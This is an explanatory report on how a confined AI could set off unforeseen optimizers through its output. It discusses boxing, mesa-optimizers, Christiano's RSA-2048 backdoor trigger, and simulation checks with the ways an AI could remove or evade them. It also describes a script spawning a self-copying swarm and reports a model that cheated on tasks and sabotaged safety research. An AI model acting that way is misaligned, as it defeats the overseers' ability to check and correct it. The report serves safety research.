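# Accidental triggering of unforeseen optimizers by a boxed AI

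## What is the worry, and what counts as an optimizer?

A confined artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm without trying to by accidentally triggering an unforeseen optimizer, that is, another goal-directed process in the outside world. This could happen when people use the AI's output. The AI researcher Leo Gao made this argument in 2022 in *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* and a follow-up post, both on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety.

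Suppose a company keeps a very capable AI on an isolated computer and lets it do nothing except answer engineers' requests. The engineers ask for a machine to run the pumps of a regional water network, and the AI returns a design. Nobody fully understands it, so the engineers test it in thousands of simulated droughts, burst mains and power cuts, and then for a year in one small town. It passes, and the region installs it. Six years later the region joins its pipes to a neighbour's, a change that no test had covered. The controller has always worked by holding the pressure at one central station inside a narrow band, which kept everybody supplied in the old network. In the enlarged network, the easiest way to hold that pressure is to drain the neighbour's reservoirs. Operators close valves and restart pumps by hand, but the controller opens other valves and compensates for the pumps. By then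 the company may have shut down the AI that designed the controller. That AI never left its computer, and it need not have wanted the neighbour to run dry.

The story is invented and milder than the outcomes that worry Gao, who writes of machines that kill everyone, but it has the same structure. Gao offers an argument without experimental evidence. The posts belong to a series, *Alignment Stream of Thought*, which opens with a warning that they are rough notes Gao may later disown. The argument also depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

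### The box

A box, or sandbox, lets an AI affect the world only through limited, checked channels. The isolated computer in the story is a box as long as somebody vets its answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a particularly strict version, the Oracle AI, which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They did so because a system much more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals, and nobody had found a general way to prevent the flaws. Restricting what such a system can do looks easier than perfecting its goals, although they found considerable difficulties with restriction too.

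Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) make a more modest case for boxing in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They argue that an advanced AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources. An unsafe one might therefore falsify its own test results, hack computers on the internet or hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware. Researchers cannot find out whether a system is safe while it is free to do these things, so they need barriers around it during tests. They treat the box as a tool for testing and agree with the critics that it is not a long-term solution.

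Critics of boxing have mostly worried that the AI would escape. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Role-playing experiments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a human guard into letting it out, suggested that the guard is a weak point. The software is another. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

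Sealing all these leaks would not have saved the neighbour's reservoirs. Even with flawless software and a guard nobody could fool or bribe, the company would still have let the pump design through, because it built the box to get useful designs, and a box that let nothing out would be safe but useless. Babcock and colleagues start their list of threats from what an AI would be motivated to do, but the kind of accident Gao describes needs no motive and happens after the box has worked as intended.

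### Two definitions of an optimizer

Researchers use the word "optimizer" in two senses, and the two disagree about quite ordinary objects.

One sense concerns behaviour. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency when something disturbs it on the way. Call the basin B and the target set T, with T much smaller than B. Start the system anywhere in B and it ends up in T; knock it to some other point of B and it still ends up in T. (A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the second condition is redundant, since a system that reaches T from everywhere in B will reach it from wherever the knock leaves it.)

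A ball in a valley counts as an optimizer. So does a short program that Flint uses to compute the square root of two. The program starts with an estimate x = 1 and minimizes (x² − 2)². At each step it computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x, until x settles near 1.41421. If someone changes x to 3 halfway through, the following steps bring it back to the same answer, whereas most software would crash or print nonsense after such a change. Billiard balls in motion don't count, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it, or a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't make a molecule that gets out tend to return.

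The more kinds of interference a system can overcome, the more strongly it optimizes in this sense. A fence across the valley will stop a ball rolling on its own, but a robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. In the water network, the operators interfered by closing valves, and the controller overcame that interference.

The other sense depends on a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A planning program and the learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights are both optimizers, but a bottle cap is not,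 because its designer did all the searching.

Both definitions exclude the bottle cap, for different reasons, and both include a chess program that compares thousands of moves before choosing one. They differ on the thermostat. Within the heater's power, a room with a heater and a thermostat can start at almost any temperature below the setting and end up close to it, and it recovers if someone opens a window for a minute. That meets Flint's definition. It doesn't meet the other, which requires search, because the thermostat only compares a reading with a setting and flips a switch.

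In *Selection vs Control*, an essay prompted by the search definition, Demski (2019) distinguishes two ways of achieving a goal. A selection process can try many options and keep the best, while a control process gets only one path through the world, so every move counts. The search definition leaves out controllers, which matters because, as Demski points out, not all of them are as limited as thermostats. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent search, and a guided missile may track its target with a simple model and steer by formula.

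The disagreement is clearer in the case of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo combined a neural network that proposes moves, called the policy network, with a hand-written tree search that looks ahead. Gao observes that the policy network, playing without the tree search, still steers the game towards positions in which it wins, even when Gao tries hard to stop it. That makes the network clearly an optimizer by the behavioural definition. By the search definition, the complete AlphaGo is an optimizer, but the network alone is one only if training happened to build some kind of search into its weights, which nobody can discover by playing against it. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given trained model met their definition, because people could not read the inside of neural networks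 well and no precise general definition of an optimizer existed.

| System | Reaches a few end states despite disturbance | Searches among options |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap on a bottle | No | No |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes | No |
| Tree | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | Yes | None built in |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Yes |

Gao sides with the behavioural definition. In another of the 2022 posts, Gao uses the name "consequentialist models" for all trained models that steer the world towards some goal, and keeps a narrower term for those that do it by explicit search. The reason is that a model that learns a slightly wrong goal in training may do great harm if it pursues that goal competently, but little if it simply breaks down, and the competence need not come from search. A large enough set of rules of thumb would be sufficient, as would, in the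 extreme case, an enormous lookup table that lists the best action for every situation. Hubinger and colleagues hold that such a table can never be an optimizer in their sense, yet it would take the same actions as one and cause the same damage.

Gao concedes two points in favour of the search definition. A search procedure is simpler than a set of heuristics that achieves the same results, so a training process that favours simplicity will tend to produce search. Heuristics may also be more likely to fail in unfamiliar surroundings, where a searching system would continue to pursue the wrong goal competently. The second point matters when a machine meets an event nobody tested for, because one that keeps working towards the wrong goal is more worrying than one that breaks down. If the pump controller had seized up when the networks merged, the region would only have had to pay for repairs.

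The drawback of the behavioural definition is its breadth. The same reviewer complained that Flint's account includes pandemics and runaway global warming, which are very different risks from AI and need different remedies. The reviewer thinks the account leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This seems right as an objection to a definition of AI risk. It matters less here, because the accident at issue includes cases where a boxed AI's answer leads somebody to release a self-copying organism, and selection among copies is one way steering can arise without a designer. Flint also remarks that the world contains countless basins of attraction, and that people use them when they "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". A boxed AI's output could tip the world into a basin that nobody knew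 was there.

In the rest of this report, "optimizer" means a system that steers its surroundings towards a narrow set of outcomes and keeps doing so when something disturbs it, whether or not it searches.

### Escapes, mesa-optimizers and outside optimizers

This report covers only optimizers that a boxed AI's output starts outside the box. People discussing boxed AI can easily confuse this with the AI itself escaping, or with an optimizer forming inside the AI during training.

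An AI escapes when it gets past the limits of its box, for instance by exploiting a software flaw or winning over a guard. It then acts directly in the world.

Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer that forms during training a mesa-optimizer. It is a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. In their example, an agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to red things, and its training record would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go straight to a red object instead of a door.

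They also give a toy calculation of when training would favour such a model. Suppose the surroundings come in N varieties, each needing a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization in total, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidate policies. Of these it spends f(x) on producing a model that can do x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. It has to spread the remainder over all N varieties, so the optimization that reaches any one of them is

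(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not, so it becomes better to leave more of the work to the model's own search. This argument relies on drastic simplifications, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. They add that some of their considerations also apply when an intelligent agent, rather than a mechanical training procedure, builds the system. If so, an AI that designs machines for varied environments has some reason to build search into them.

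The pump controller is an optimizer outside the box, in a machine that people built from the AI's answer. The AI itself may contain no mesa-optimizer. The cases can also combine, since the controller might be a trained model with its own mesa-optimizer. Gao at first treated the whole problem as one about mesa-optimizers, as the title of the first post shows, but later added a note that it is a more general problem with training systems that pursue consequences.

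A world model is a program that predicts what will follow from an action. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to disclose what they know, describes a simple example in SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a vault. Its predictor takes in what a camera has shown so far and a sequence of possible actions, and returns what the camera would show next. A rollout is one simulated run of the future inside a world model. Gao considers a safeguard that performs rollouts of every action an AI proposes and blocks any action whose rollout ends badly. Gao sometimes calls this safeguard a "box" too, but below it is always called the simulation check, and "box" means only the confinement.

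A trigger is an event or input that sets off a process that has so far been harmless. In the water network, the trigger was the joining of the pipes. Gao's usual example is the appearance of the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody could factor it when Gao wrote, so no simulation could include the event.

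## How could a check that simulates every action miss the danger?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used RSA-2048 to show how adversarial training could fail. In this training, a second program, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the model is penalized for each one found. If the adversary could find every such input, developers would get a model that behaves acceptably on any input.

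Christiano imagines a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves well until it sees a solution, then badly. Even an adversary that understands this model perfectly can't produce an input that makes it misbehave, because the input would have to contain the solution. The model therefore behaves well throughout training, then misbehaves after deployment whenever somebody solves the puzzle. Christiano called the example silly, but it shows that testing can fail even when the testers know exactly what they are looking for.

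### Easy to recognise, hard to produce

RSA-2048 is the product of two prime numbers. It is named for its 2,048 binary digits and has 617 decimal digits. It is one of the challenge numbers from RSA Laboratories, a computer-security firm whose factoring competition ended in 2007, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*.

Factoring a number is much harder than checking the answer. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some patience, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute by multiplying. For a 617-digit number such as RSA-2048, a computer can still do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but it has no practical hope of finding the factors. A model triggered by the factors therefore needs very little machinery to recognize them. Whenever it reads two numbers greater than one, it multiplies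 them and compares the product with a stored copy of RSA-2048.

The best known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, needs roughly

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number N. That comes to about 2^82 steps for a number of 896 binary digits and about 2^117 for one of 2,048. People can now manage the first. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, printed the factors of the 896-bit challenge number, which Weis had found on 19 September with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, this took about 30 years of graphics-processor time, spread over as many as 2,048 processors. By the formula, RSA-2048 would take some 35 billion times as much, or about a trillion processor-years. That figure ignores memory and other practical bottlenecks, so only its order of magnitude means anything.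 *New RSA number factored* gives a somewhat smaller gap, 33 doublings of effort between RSA-2048 and an 862-bit number that fell the same month, which is a factor of about nine billion. On 1 December 2026 the tracker still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored.

A shortcut, such as a large quantum computer, could produce the factors sooner. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that about 23,000 quantum bits of a particular type could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days if one of the two main kinds of error never occurs. According to the tracker, quantum hardware has so far factored the number 21.

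New mathematics would be another shortcut, and AI has made its arrival harder to predict. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 the agents made attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper but left 2,048-bit keys secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced together that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not say which systems the weaknesses affect. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) had already inferred from a US government notice that the problem is in 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of codes, and that RSA might work as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, found the wording of the same notice inconclusive. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet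 company Cloudflare and had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too, in a post that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

So far nobody has published the factors. If someone does, the same argument works with another puzzle, such as finding an input that the standard hash function SHA-512 turns into a string of zeros. That example is slightly worse because nobody has proved that such an input exists.

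### From the model to the world

A natural reply to Christiano is to keep testing after training ends. Gao considers a version of this idea in the first of the 2022 posts, the simulation check, which blocks any action whose rollouts end badly. Gao assumes that people can recognize a bad ending, but regards that as a large, separate unsolved problem.

The simulation check handles Christiano's model surprisingly well. Suppose the model operates the floodgates above a valley, and somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048. The model reads them and proposes to open every gate. A rollout shows the valley under water, so the check blocks the action. Spreading the attack over several innocent-looking steps wouldn't help, because the puzzle hides this behavior only until somebody solves it. Once the factors are public, the engineers can feed them to the simulated model in every rollout.

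The danger must therefore come from something the AI does before Tuesday that leaves the check unable to stop what happens afterwards. Gao gives several examples. The AI might rewrite itself and remove the check. This looks excellent in rollouts, because the AI works more efficiently without the check and nothing goes wrong in any future the world model can produce. It might improve itself and introduce a bug, on purpose or by accident, that makes it possible to evade the check. If the engineers forbid it to alter itself, it might make a copy without the check. They could also forbid it to create new agents, but they would have to define "agent", and Gao expects that any definition would leave many ways to build something dangerous that doesn't count as one. Gao doubts that anyone can keep an AI from all such actions, but admits to not having thought about it much.

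A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let action a lead to state w, and let T be the set of all triggers that might occur, counting "nothing unusual happens" as one of them. Write H(w, t) = 1 if trigger t leads from w to harm, and H(w, t) = 0 if it doesn't. Then

w is vulnerable if H(w, t) = 1 for at least one t in T.

The check can simulate only some of the triggers, a subset S of T. Even if it predicts those perfectly,

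the check passes a if H(w, t) = 0 for every t in S.

It lets through every vulnerable state whose harmful triggers all lie outside S.

S grows with time. The factors of RSA-896 lay outside it in August 2026, but since September anyone can paste them into a simulation. A larger S helps only with decisions that people have yet to make. If they approved a in August, the check isn't repeated before w can lead to harm. In September they can discover the mistake, but the check can no longer prevent it.

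Retraining the AI to penalise misbehaviour caught in simulation can make matters worse. Training may remove the bad behaviour or confine it to triggers outside S, and the AI scores the same either way. Gao thinks there is a good chance of the second outcome, particularly if human values are so complicated that simpler, wrong goals are easier to learn. This problem concerns an AI with bad aims of its own, but an accident requires only the gap between S and T.

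### The dummy test and the machine it misses

In the follow-up post, Gao looks for a way to close the gap without the factors. Finding out exactly whether a state is vulnerable would require simulating the trigger, which nobody can do, but it would be enough to know whether the state *could* be vulnerable. For example, one would want to stop an AI from removing its own safeguard even if it might turn out to be harmless.

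Gao's test uses a dummy AI that behaves normally until it sees a phrase such as "chariots chariots", and then tries to kill everyone. The engineers put the dummy in the real AI's place inside the simulation. They simulate the proposed action, show the dummy the phrase, and watch whether the simulated check stops the dummy. If the dummy succeeds, the proposed action must have damaged the check, so they reject the action. A smoke alarm's test button similarly lets the owner find a dead battery without lighting a fire. An AI that had removed its check would fail the test at once. The test is less reliable for subtle bugs, because the check will look sound if the dummy can't find a bug that a cleverer system could exploit.

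Gao then gives "a huge counterexample" to the test. Suppose the AI proposes building a complicated machine that nobody understands. Building it leaves the check intact, so the dummy sees its phrase, tries to kill everyone and fails, and the test finds no problem. Ordinary rollouts also look fine, because the machine behaves well in every future that the world model can produce. But the machine acts on the world directly, so when the factors appear, its actions don't have to go through the check that the test showed to be working. The pump controller was such a machine, with the joining of the pipes as the trigger instead of the factors.

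The engineers could insist on understanding everything the AI wants to build, but then they would advance no faster than human science and lose much of the reason for having the AI. Or they could apply the check to the machine as well, so that it too may only propose actions. Gao objects that any change to the real world might be setting something up for later. To be consistent, the engineers would have to hold back every change, which would make the AI useless. If they reject both options, they have to let through things they don't understand. Gao suggests a partial solution, which is to ask the AI itself whether an action leads to a vulnerable state, but this would require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

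The second option deserves more credit than Gao gives it. The region could have required the pump controller to submit each valve command to a simulation before carrying it out. On the day the networks merged, the rollouts would have started from the enlarged network and shown the neighbour's reservoirs draining. Keeping the simulation running and up to date for six years would have been expensive but useful. This remedy is limited, though, because many products issue no commands. Nobody can delay a new microbe's next cell division until a rollout finishes, or hold back the effects of advice that thousands of people have already read.

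### A case with four actions

A made-up example shows how these safeguards combine. A water company wants to cut the electricity bill for its pumps, and its AI proposes four actions:

- a1: replace the worn bearings in the pumps.
- a2: let the AI set the pumps from hour to hour, with every setting going through the simulation check.
- a3: do the same without the check, so that the AI can react faster.
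- a4: build a separate controller to the AI's design, which nobody at the company understands.

Suppose both the AI and the controller would flood the valley if they saw the factors of RSA-2048, and the company doesn't know this.

| Action | Saving | Drought | Power cut | Dummy sees test phrase | Factors appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: new bearings | 2% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| a2: AI with check | 5% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe, as the check blocks the flood |
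| a3: AI without check | 8% | Safe | Safe | Harm | Harm |
| a4: separate controller | 12% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Harm |

The company takes the passing action that saves the most. At first it can simulate droughts and power cuts, so S has two members. All four actions pass, and the company builds the controller. If it adds the dummy test, a3 no longer passes, but the company still builds the controller. a4 differs from the safe actions only in the last column, which the company can't compute.

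The water company could instead refuse whatever its engineers don't understand. That would leave it with the new bearings and perhaps a2, since anybody can understand a single pump setting even without knowing the reasons for it. The company would give up at least seven percentage points of savings, which it could accept. If a4 were a cure for a common cancer, the pressure to allow it would be much greater.

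The example assumes that the riskier actions also save more. Gao gives some reason to expect this, since a safeguard is a constraint and an AI can usually get more done without it, but the definitions don't require it. If the bearings had saved the most, the company would have been safe without any check.

### Why every world model leaves something out

The company can't rely on a perfect world model to make S include all of T, because any model it has is smaller than the world and part of it.

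A computer with n bits of memory can be in 2^n different states. The world includes that computer, and if everything else amounts to even one more bit, the world can be in 2^(n+1) states. The computer's model of the world must therefore represent some different states in the same way. Where two of these have different futures, the model will get at least one of them wrong.

The model is also part of the world, so the future it is supposed to predict includes the model. To predict next week exactly, it would have to predict the rollouts it will run next week and whatever people decide based on them. The dummy test has this problem because it needs a working copy of the check inside the check's own simulation, and that copy has to be cruder than the original or the computer would never finish. Faster computers pose a similar problem. Gao mentions them as a second example of something people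 can foresee but can't simulate, since today's machines are too slow to run the programs that faster ones will.

*Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as a general problem for agents that live inside the environment they reason about. Such an agent can't hold an exact model of its surroundings or think through every possible course of action. One reader of the essay connected it to Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and concluded that an agent with a simplified model will choose worse actions than it might have. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a thermostat works well without a model of the room's contents.

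A model can safely leave out details that make no difference. Suppose a robot deals cards from a shuffled pack and can see only whether each one is red or black. The 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders. But to predict the next colour as well as anyone could, the robot only needs to know how many red and black cards remain, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 cases. Some researchers hope to use this principle to build simulated worlds for testing AI, keeping only what the AI can perceive or affect.

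A simulation check can't simplify its model in quite the same way. It has to predict what happens to people, possibly years after the AI's last observation, and this may depend on things the AI never perceived. Engineers who simulate a bridge know from long experience that they must include the wind and can omit the colour of the paint. But when they simulate a machine that nobody understands, they don't know which of the omitted details it will respond to. This ignorance is a bigger problem than the size of the model, and a larger computer would not fix it.

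### How much depends on the cryptography?

The RSA-2048 case is a poor example of an accident. A machine triggered by the factors must contain something that multiplies pairs of numbers and compares each product with one particular 617-digit number. A malicious designer could build that in, but it is very hard to see how it would arise by chance. Gao calls the example contrived and concedes that it would be "a pretty unnatural thing to accidentally stumble upon".

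Gao uses this example because it is the worst case. No amount of effort would have given the engineers the factors, so the problem can't be dismissed by saying they should have tried harder. Gao also expects a solution for the worst case to work in milder ones. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean the milder cases are as hopeless as the worst one.

In ordinary cases, S falls short of T even without cryptography, because there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Suppose the behaviour of a water network depends on 40 conditions, each either present or absent. That gives 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion. A computer that runs a million rollouts a second would get through them in 13 days, but with 80 conditions it would need 38 billion years.

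The engineers are much better off than this suggests if the harm depends on only a few conditions at a time. Among 80 conditions there are 3,160 pairs, and each pair has four settings, so 12,640 rollouts would expose any fault that a particular setting of two conditions always triggers. Testing every triple would take 657,280 rollouts, which the same computer could run in under a second. The factors of RSA-2048 can't be found this way, because only the complete factors work and a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Ordinary triggers often have near misses. A simulation in which the region borrowed a little water from its neighbour during a drought might have shown the controller pulling harder than it should, hinting at what would happen when the pipes joined.

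Christiano's proposal to let the adversary describe an input without producing it could also weaken the cryptographic case. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops this proposal. The adversary could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could be expected to pass that test. If engineers can read the code of Christiano's model, they can find the line that compares the product with RSA-2048, set its result to "equal", and see what the model does. If they can't read how a machine works, they don't know where that line is or whether it exists. Here too the obstacle is that nobody understands the machine, and the difficulty of factoring matters little.

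A less accurate world model increases the number of vulnerable states that the check passes, because it leaves some triggers out of S and gets the consequences wrong for some that are in it. The second kind of error can occur even in familiar conditions, and Gao considers this inability to foresee consequences more fundamental than the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Gao also remarks that a less accurate model makes vulnerable states easier to stumble into because there will be more of them. This is not quite right on the definition given earlier, since whether a state is vulnerable depends on the world and not on anybody's model of it. Gao at first held that a weak optimizer, which selects its actions only mildly, would still be likely to end up in a vulnerable state, but later withdrew that claim.

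The argument still holds without cryptography, but in a weaker form. With RSA-2048, some dangerous machines would pass every test that anyone could run today, whereas ordinary prediction error means only that a machine may pass all the tests that people did run. How often this happens depends on how many conditions interact and whether the important ones are on the engineers' list. The calculations about pairs and triples assume such a list. The water engineers could easily have simulated the joined pipes, but they had not listed a merger with the neighbour as a condition to test.

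## Could an AI with no aims of its own start one through its answers?

The engineers in the water story knew they were installing a controller because they had asked for one. An AI with no aims of its own could also start an optimizer that nobody requested. It might answer an ordinary question with a program that pursues a goal, or recommend building a second AI. People might also make its forecasts come true by acting on them, or train another model on its text.

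### A question about paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, describes a user with a text predictor that seems very safe. It has learned only to continue text, has no goals, keeps no memory between answers, and can do about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the predictor names two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and it returns a shell script, a short list of commands for a computer to run. The script prompts the predictor for a list of ways to get paperclips. For each one, it prompts the predictor again for code to carry out the idea, then runs that code immediately without showing it to anyone.

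The AI needs no motive to suggest such a script. It predicts what a helpful assistant would write, and an assistant who knew that language models can write simple programs might well suggest one. The predictor has no information about how people run it, but the first line of the conversation mentions a language model, so it makes up a plausible command for calling one. The user then runs the script, so that step requires no motive from the AI either.

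The user in the story reads the script and decides not to run it. The essayist then considers what might have happened otherwise. The code might have crashed, or it might have been a nuisance, sending thousands of emails or placing a dozen orders with Amazon. In the third version, one call infers from its instructions that it is part of a system that should coordinate its parts, and it suggests measuring the remaining time and telling later calls about it. This requires rebuilding the parent script. Later calls improve the new version, and copies spread to every computer for which the user's command history contains a login. One branch starts recording its results in a database, gets ahead of the others and shuts them down. The swarm, which nobody designed or wanted, eventually kills the user.

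The first steps are easy to believe, but the later ones get steadily harder. The script wouldn't work as printed, because the command for calling the model is invented and a misspelled variable name leaves the idea out of each request for code to implement it. A user could fix both errors in a minute. The essayist already calls the script an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, but it isn't yet an optimizer in the sense used here. It tries each idea once, never checks how many paperclips have arrived, and doesn't make up for failed orders. One more line would make it an optimizer, such as an instruction to count the confirmed orders and start again if there are too few. An innocent question could therefore easily produce a modest optimizer.

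The self-improving swarm needs much more to go right. If a plan has 50 steps and each works 95 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 8 percent of the time. The essayist replies that only one branch has to survive and that a clever model writes code that handles errors. With a thousand independent branches, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but these branches all rely on the same model and will tend to fail in the same places. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how good the model is. At 99.9 percent per step, a single branch would finish all 50 steps about 95 percent of the time.

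Nobody had to run the script, and the essayist concedes that this makes the predictor much safer than an agent that wanted its code to run, which would have argued for the script or disguised it. A careful user can prevent any harm from their own copy by declining to run it, but other people may still run theirs. If 100,000 people receive such scripts and 99.9 percent of them decline, 100 people still run one. Reading the script first helps only so much, because it doesn't yet contain the dangerous plans. Those arrive only when the model answers, so anyone who wants to know what the script will do must predict the model's answers.

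Many people also no longer read a model's code before it runs. They use tools that let the model write and run code by itself, because that is what makes the tools useful. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, gave an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. They then had it work on real safety research in Claude Code, one of these tools, and it tried to sabotage the research. Unlike the predictor in the story, that model had acquired bad habits in training, but it didn't have to persuade anyone to run its code.

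### Advice to build a helper

In the essay, when the user forbids the predictor to call itself, it recommends giving the job to another model. The user rules this out too and asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory. The advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology, which anyone could turn into a weapon. The user then asks for help with existing technology instead. Computers get better, building AI gets easier, and somebody else builds a dangerous one. The essayist concludes that the danger lies in being very good at general tasks, because the best solutions include dangerous ones whether or not anything wants to use them. The further claim that all models will eventually kill people by way of agents is much too strong, and the story doesn't support it, since in one of its endings the user orders paperclips online and gets on with the day.

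The step from "do it yourself" to "get a helper" is convincing, though, because a helper AI is useful for almost any task. It can work in many places at once, react in milliseconds where the boxed AI answers one question a day, and keep working after the boxed AI is shut down. The boxed AI in the water story could have recommended a new setting for each pump every hour, but a controller on site is plainly better. Babcock and colleagues argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources. Here the reason to use a helper comes from the task, so it applies even to an AI that has no goal. People who ask for the best way to run pumps or search for new medicines will often get an answer that includes a second AI.

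Somebody then has to turn the task into a goal for the helper. An agent that has an explicit utility function, meaning a formula by which it scores outcomes, can give the same function to an agent it builds. One participant in an exchange on an AI safety forum saw no difficulty in this for any agent that can build another. But a trained network has billions of weights and no line that states its goal, and a predictor without aims has no goal to copy.

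The AI could instead give the helper a goal, such as keeping the pressure at the central station steady, because in all the AI's records everybody had water when that pressure was steady. Or it could train the helper on examples, with the same risk as in the maze of red doors. Tests don't reveal either mistake as long as achieving the stand-in goal also achieves the real one, as it did in the water network for six years.

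A complete copy of the first AI would avoid the translation, but it would work under new instructions and outside the box. Language models can behave very differently when their instructions change, as the experiments on training data described below show.

An AI that can design a helper might also foresee that a helper with the wrong goal could interfere with its own plans. A prudent AI would then test the helper thoroughly or not build it. This safeguard depends on the AI having long-term plans and being able to verify another AI's goals. The paperclip predictor has no plans for a bad helper to disrupt. An AI that does have plans may be unable to check the helper's goals. People have the same problem, and many of them build AIs whose goals they can't verify even though they see the danger. Even a perfectly faithful helper could be dangerous if the first AI's own goals were bad. The risk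 of this kind of accident is probably highest at an intermediate level of ability, where an AI can design a capable helper but can't verify its goals.

The same forum exchange also considered who would be to blame. One participant imagined a user who learns by watching an AI work. The AI demonstrates a trick: it instructs every subordinate agent to help whatever deliberately caused that agent to exist. The user copies the trick into a new AI and runs it in a box, where it behaves well until it realizes that the first AI was behind its creation. The other participant replied that common sense would keep a user from copying opaque blocks of code. They also argued that if the user makes a mistake that no superhuman manipulation forced, it is not very useful to attribute the resulting attack to the first AI rather than to the new AI and the user who built it.

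This seems right for classifying the ways an AI can attack, but it does nothing to make the accident less likely. Common sense can keep people from pasting a stranger's code into their computer, but it wouldn't lead a region to reject a pump design that has passed thousands of simulations and a year of trials. The water engineers made no mistake that a sensible colleague would have pointed out. To prevent accidents, it is more useful to ask who could have stopped this one most easily. With a ten-line script that is the user, but with an incomprehensible machine it may be the developer who offered to design it.

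### Predictions that people act on

Even if a wary user asks an AI only for forecasts, those forecasts can affect what happens, because people act on them. If a shop bakes exactly as many loaves as a program predicts it will sell, it can never sell more than that, so its sales figures can't show that the prediction was too low. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true because somebody makes it, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely to.

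In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine meant only to forecast accurately ends up interfering with the world. If it announces that stocks will rise, they rise. A mathematician in the story points out that the machine's forecasts might not settle on a self-fulfilling answer, and could instead cycle or wander forever.

An invented bank makes the difficulty clearer. Its depositors read the machine's forecast p of the chance that the bank fails this year. If p is below 10 percent they stay calm, and the true chance is 2 percent. If p is higher they withdraw their money, and the true chance is 99 percent. Write f(p) for the chance of failure once the forecast is public. An honest forecast must satisfy

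f(p) = p,

and two numbers do, 2 percent and 99 percent. Whichever one the machine publishes will be correct. Suppose its developers score it by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is then p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the calm year and 0.0099 for the bank run. The score slightly favours ruin because ruin is easier to predict.

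Whether a machine would look for forecasts that make themselves come true depends on its training. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, the forum user John_Maxwell (2019) doubted that it would by default, and offered the prize for a clear account of how things could go wrong. When developers train a model on a fixed archive of past events, its forecasts can't change the outcomes it has to match, so training doesn't reward it for causing them. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that developers might instead let the machine make real forecasts, wait, and adjust it according to what happened. Training would then favour versions whose forecasts come true, even when the forecasts themselves cause the outcomes. John_Maxwell regarded this as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Finnveden answered that people could set it up while believing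 that they were training an ordinary predictor, so the problem might arise by accident.

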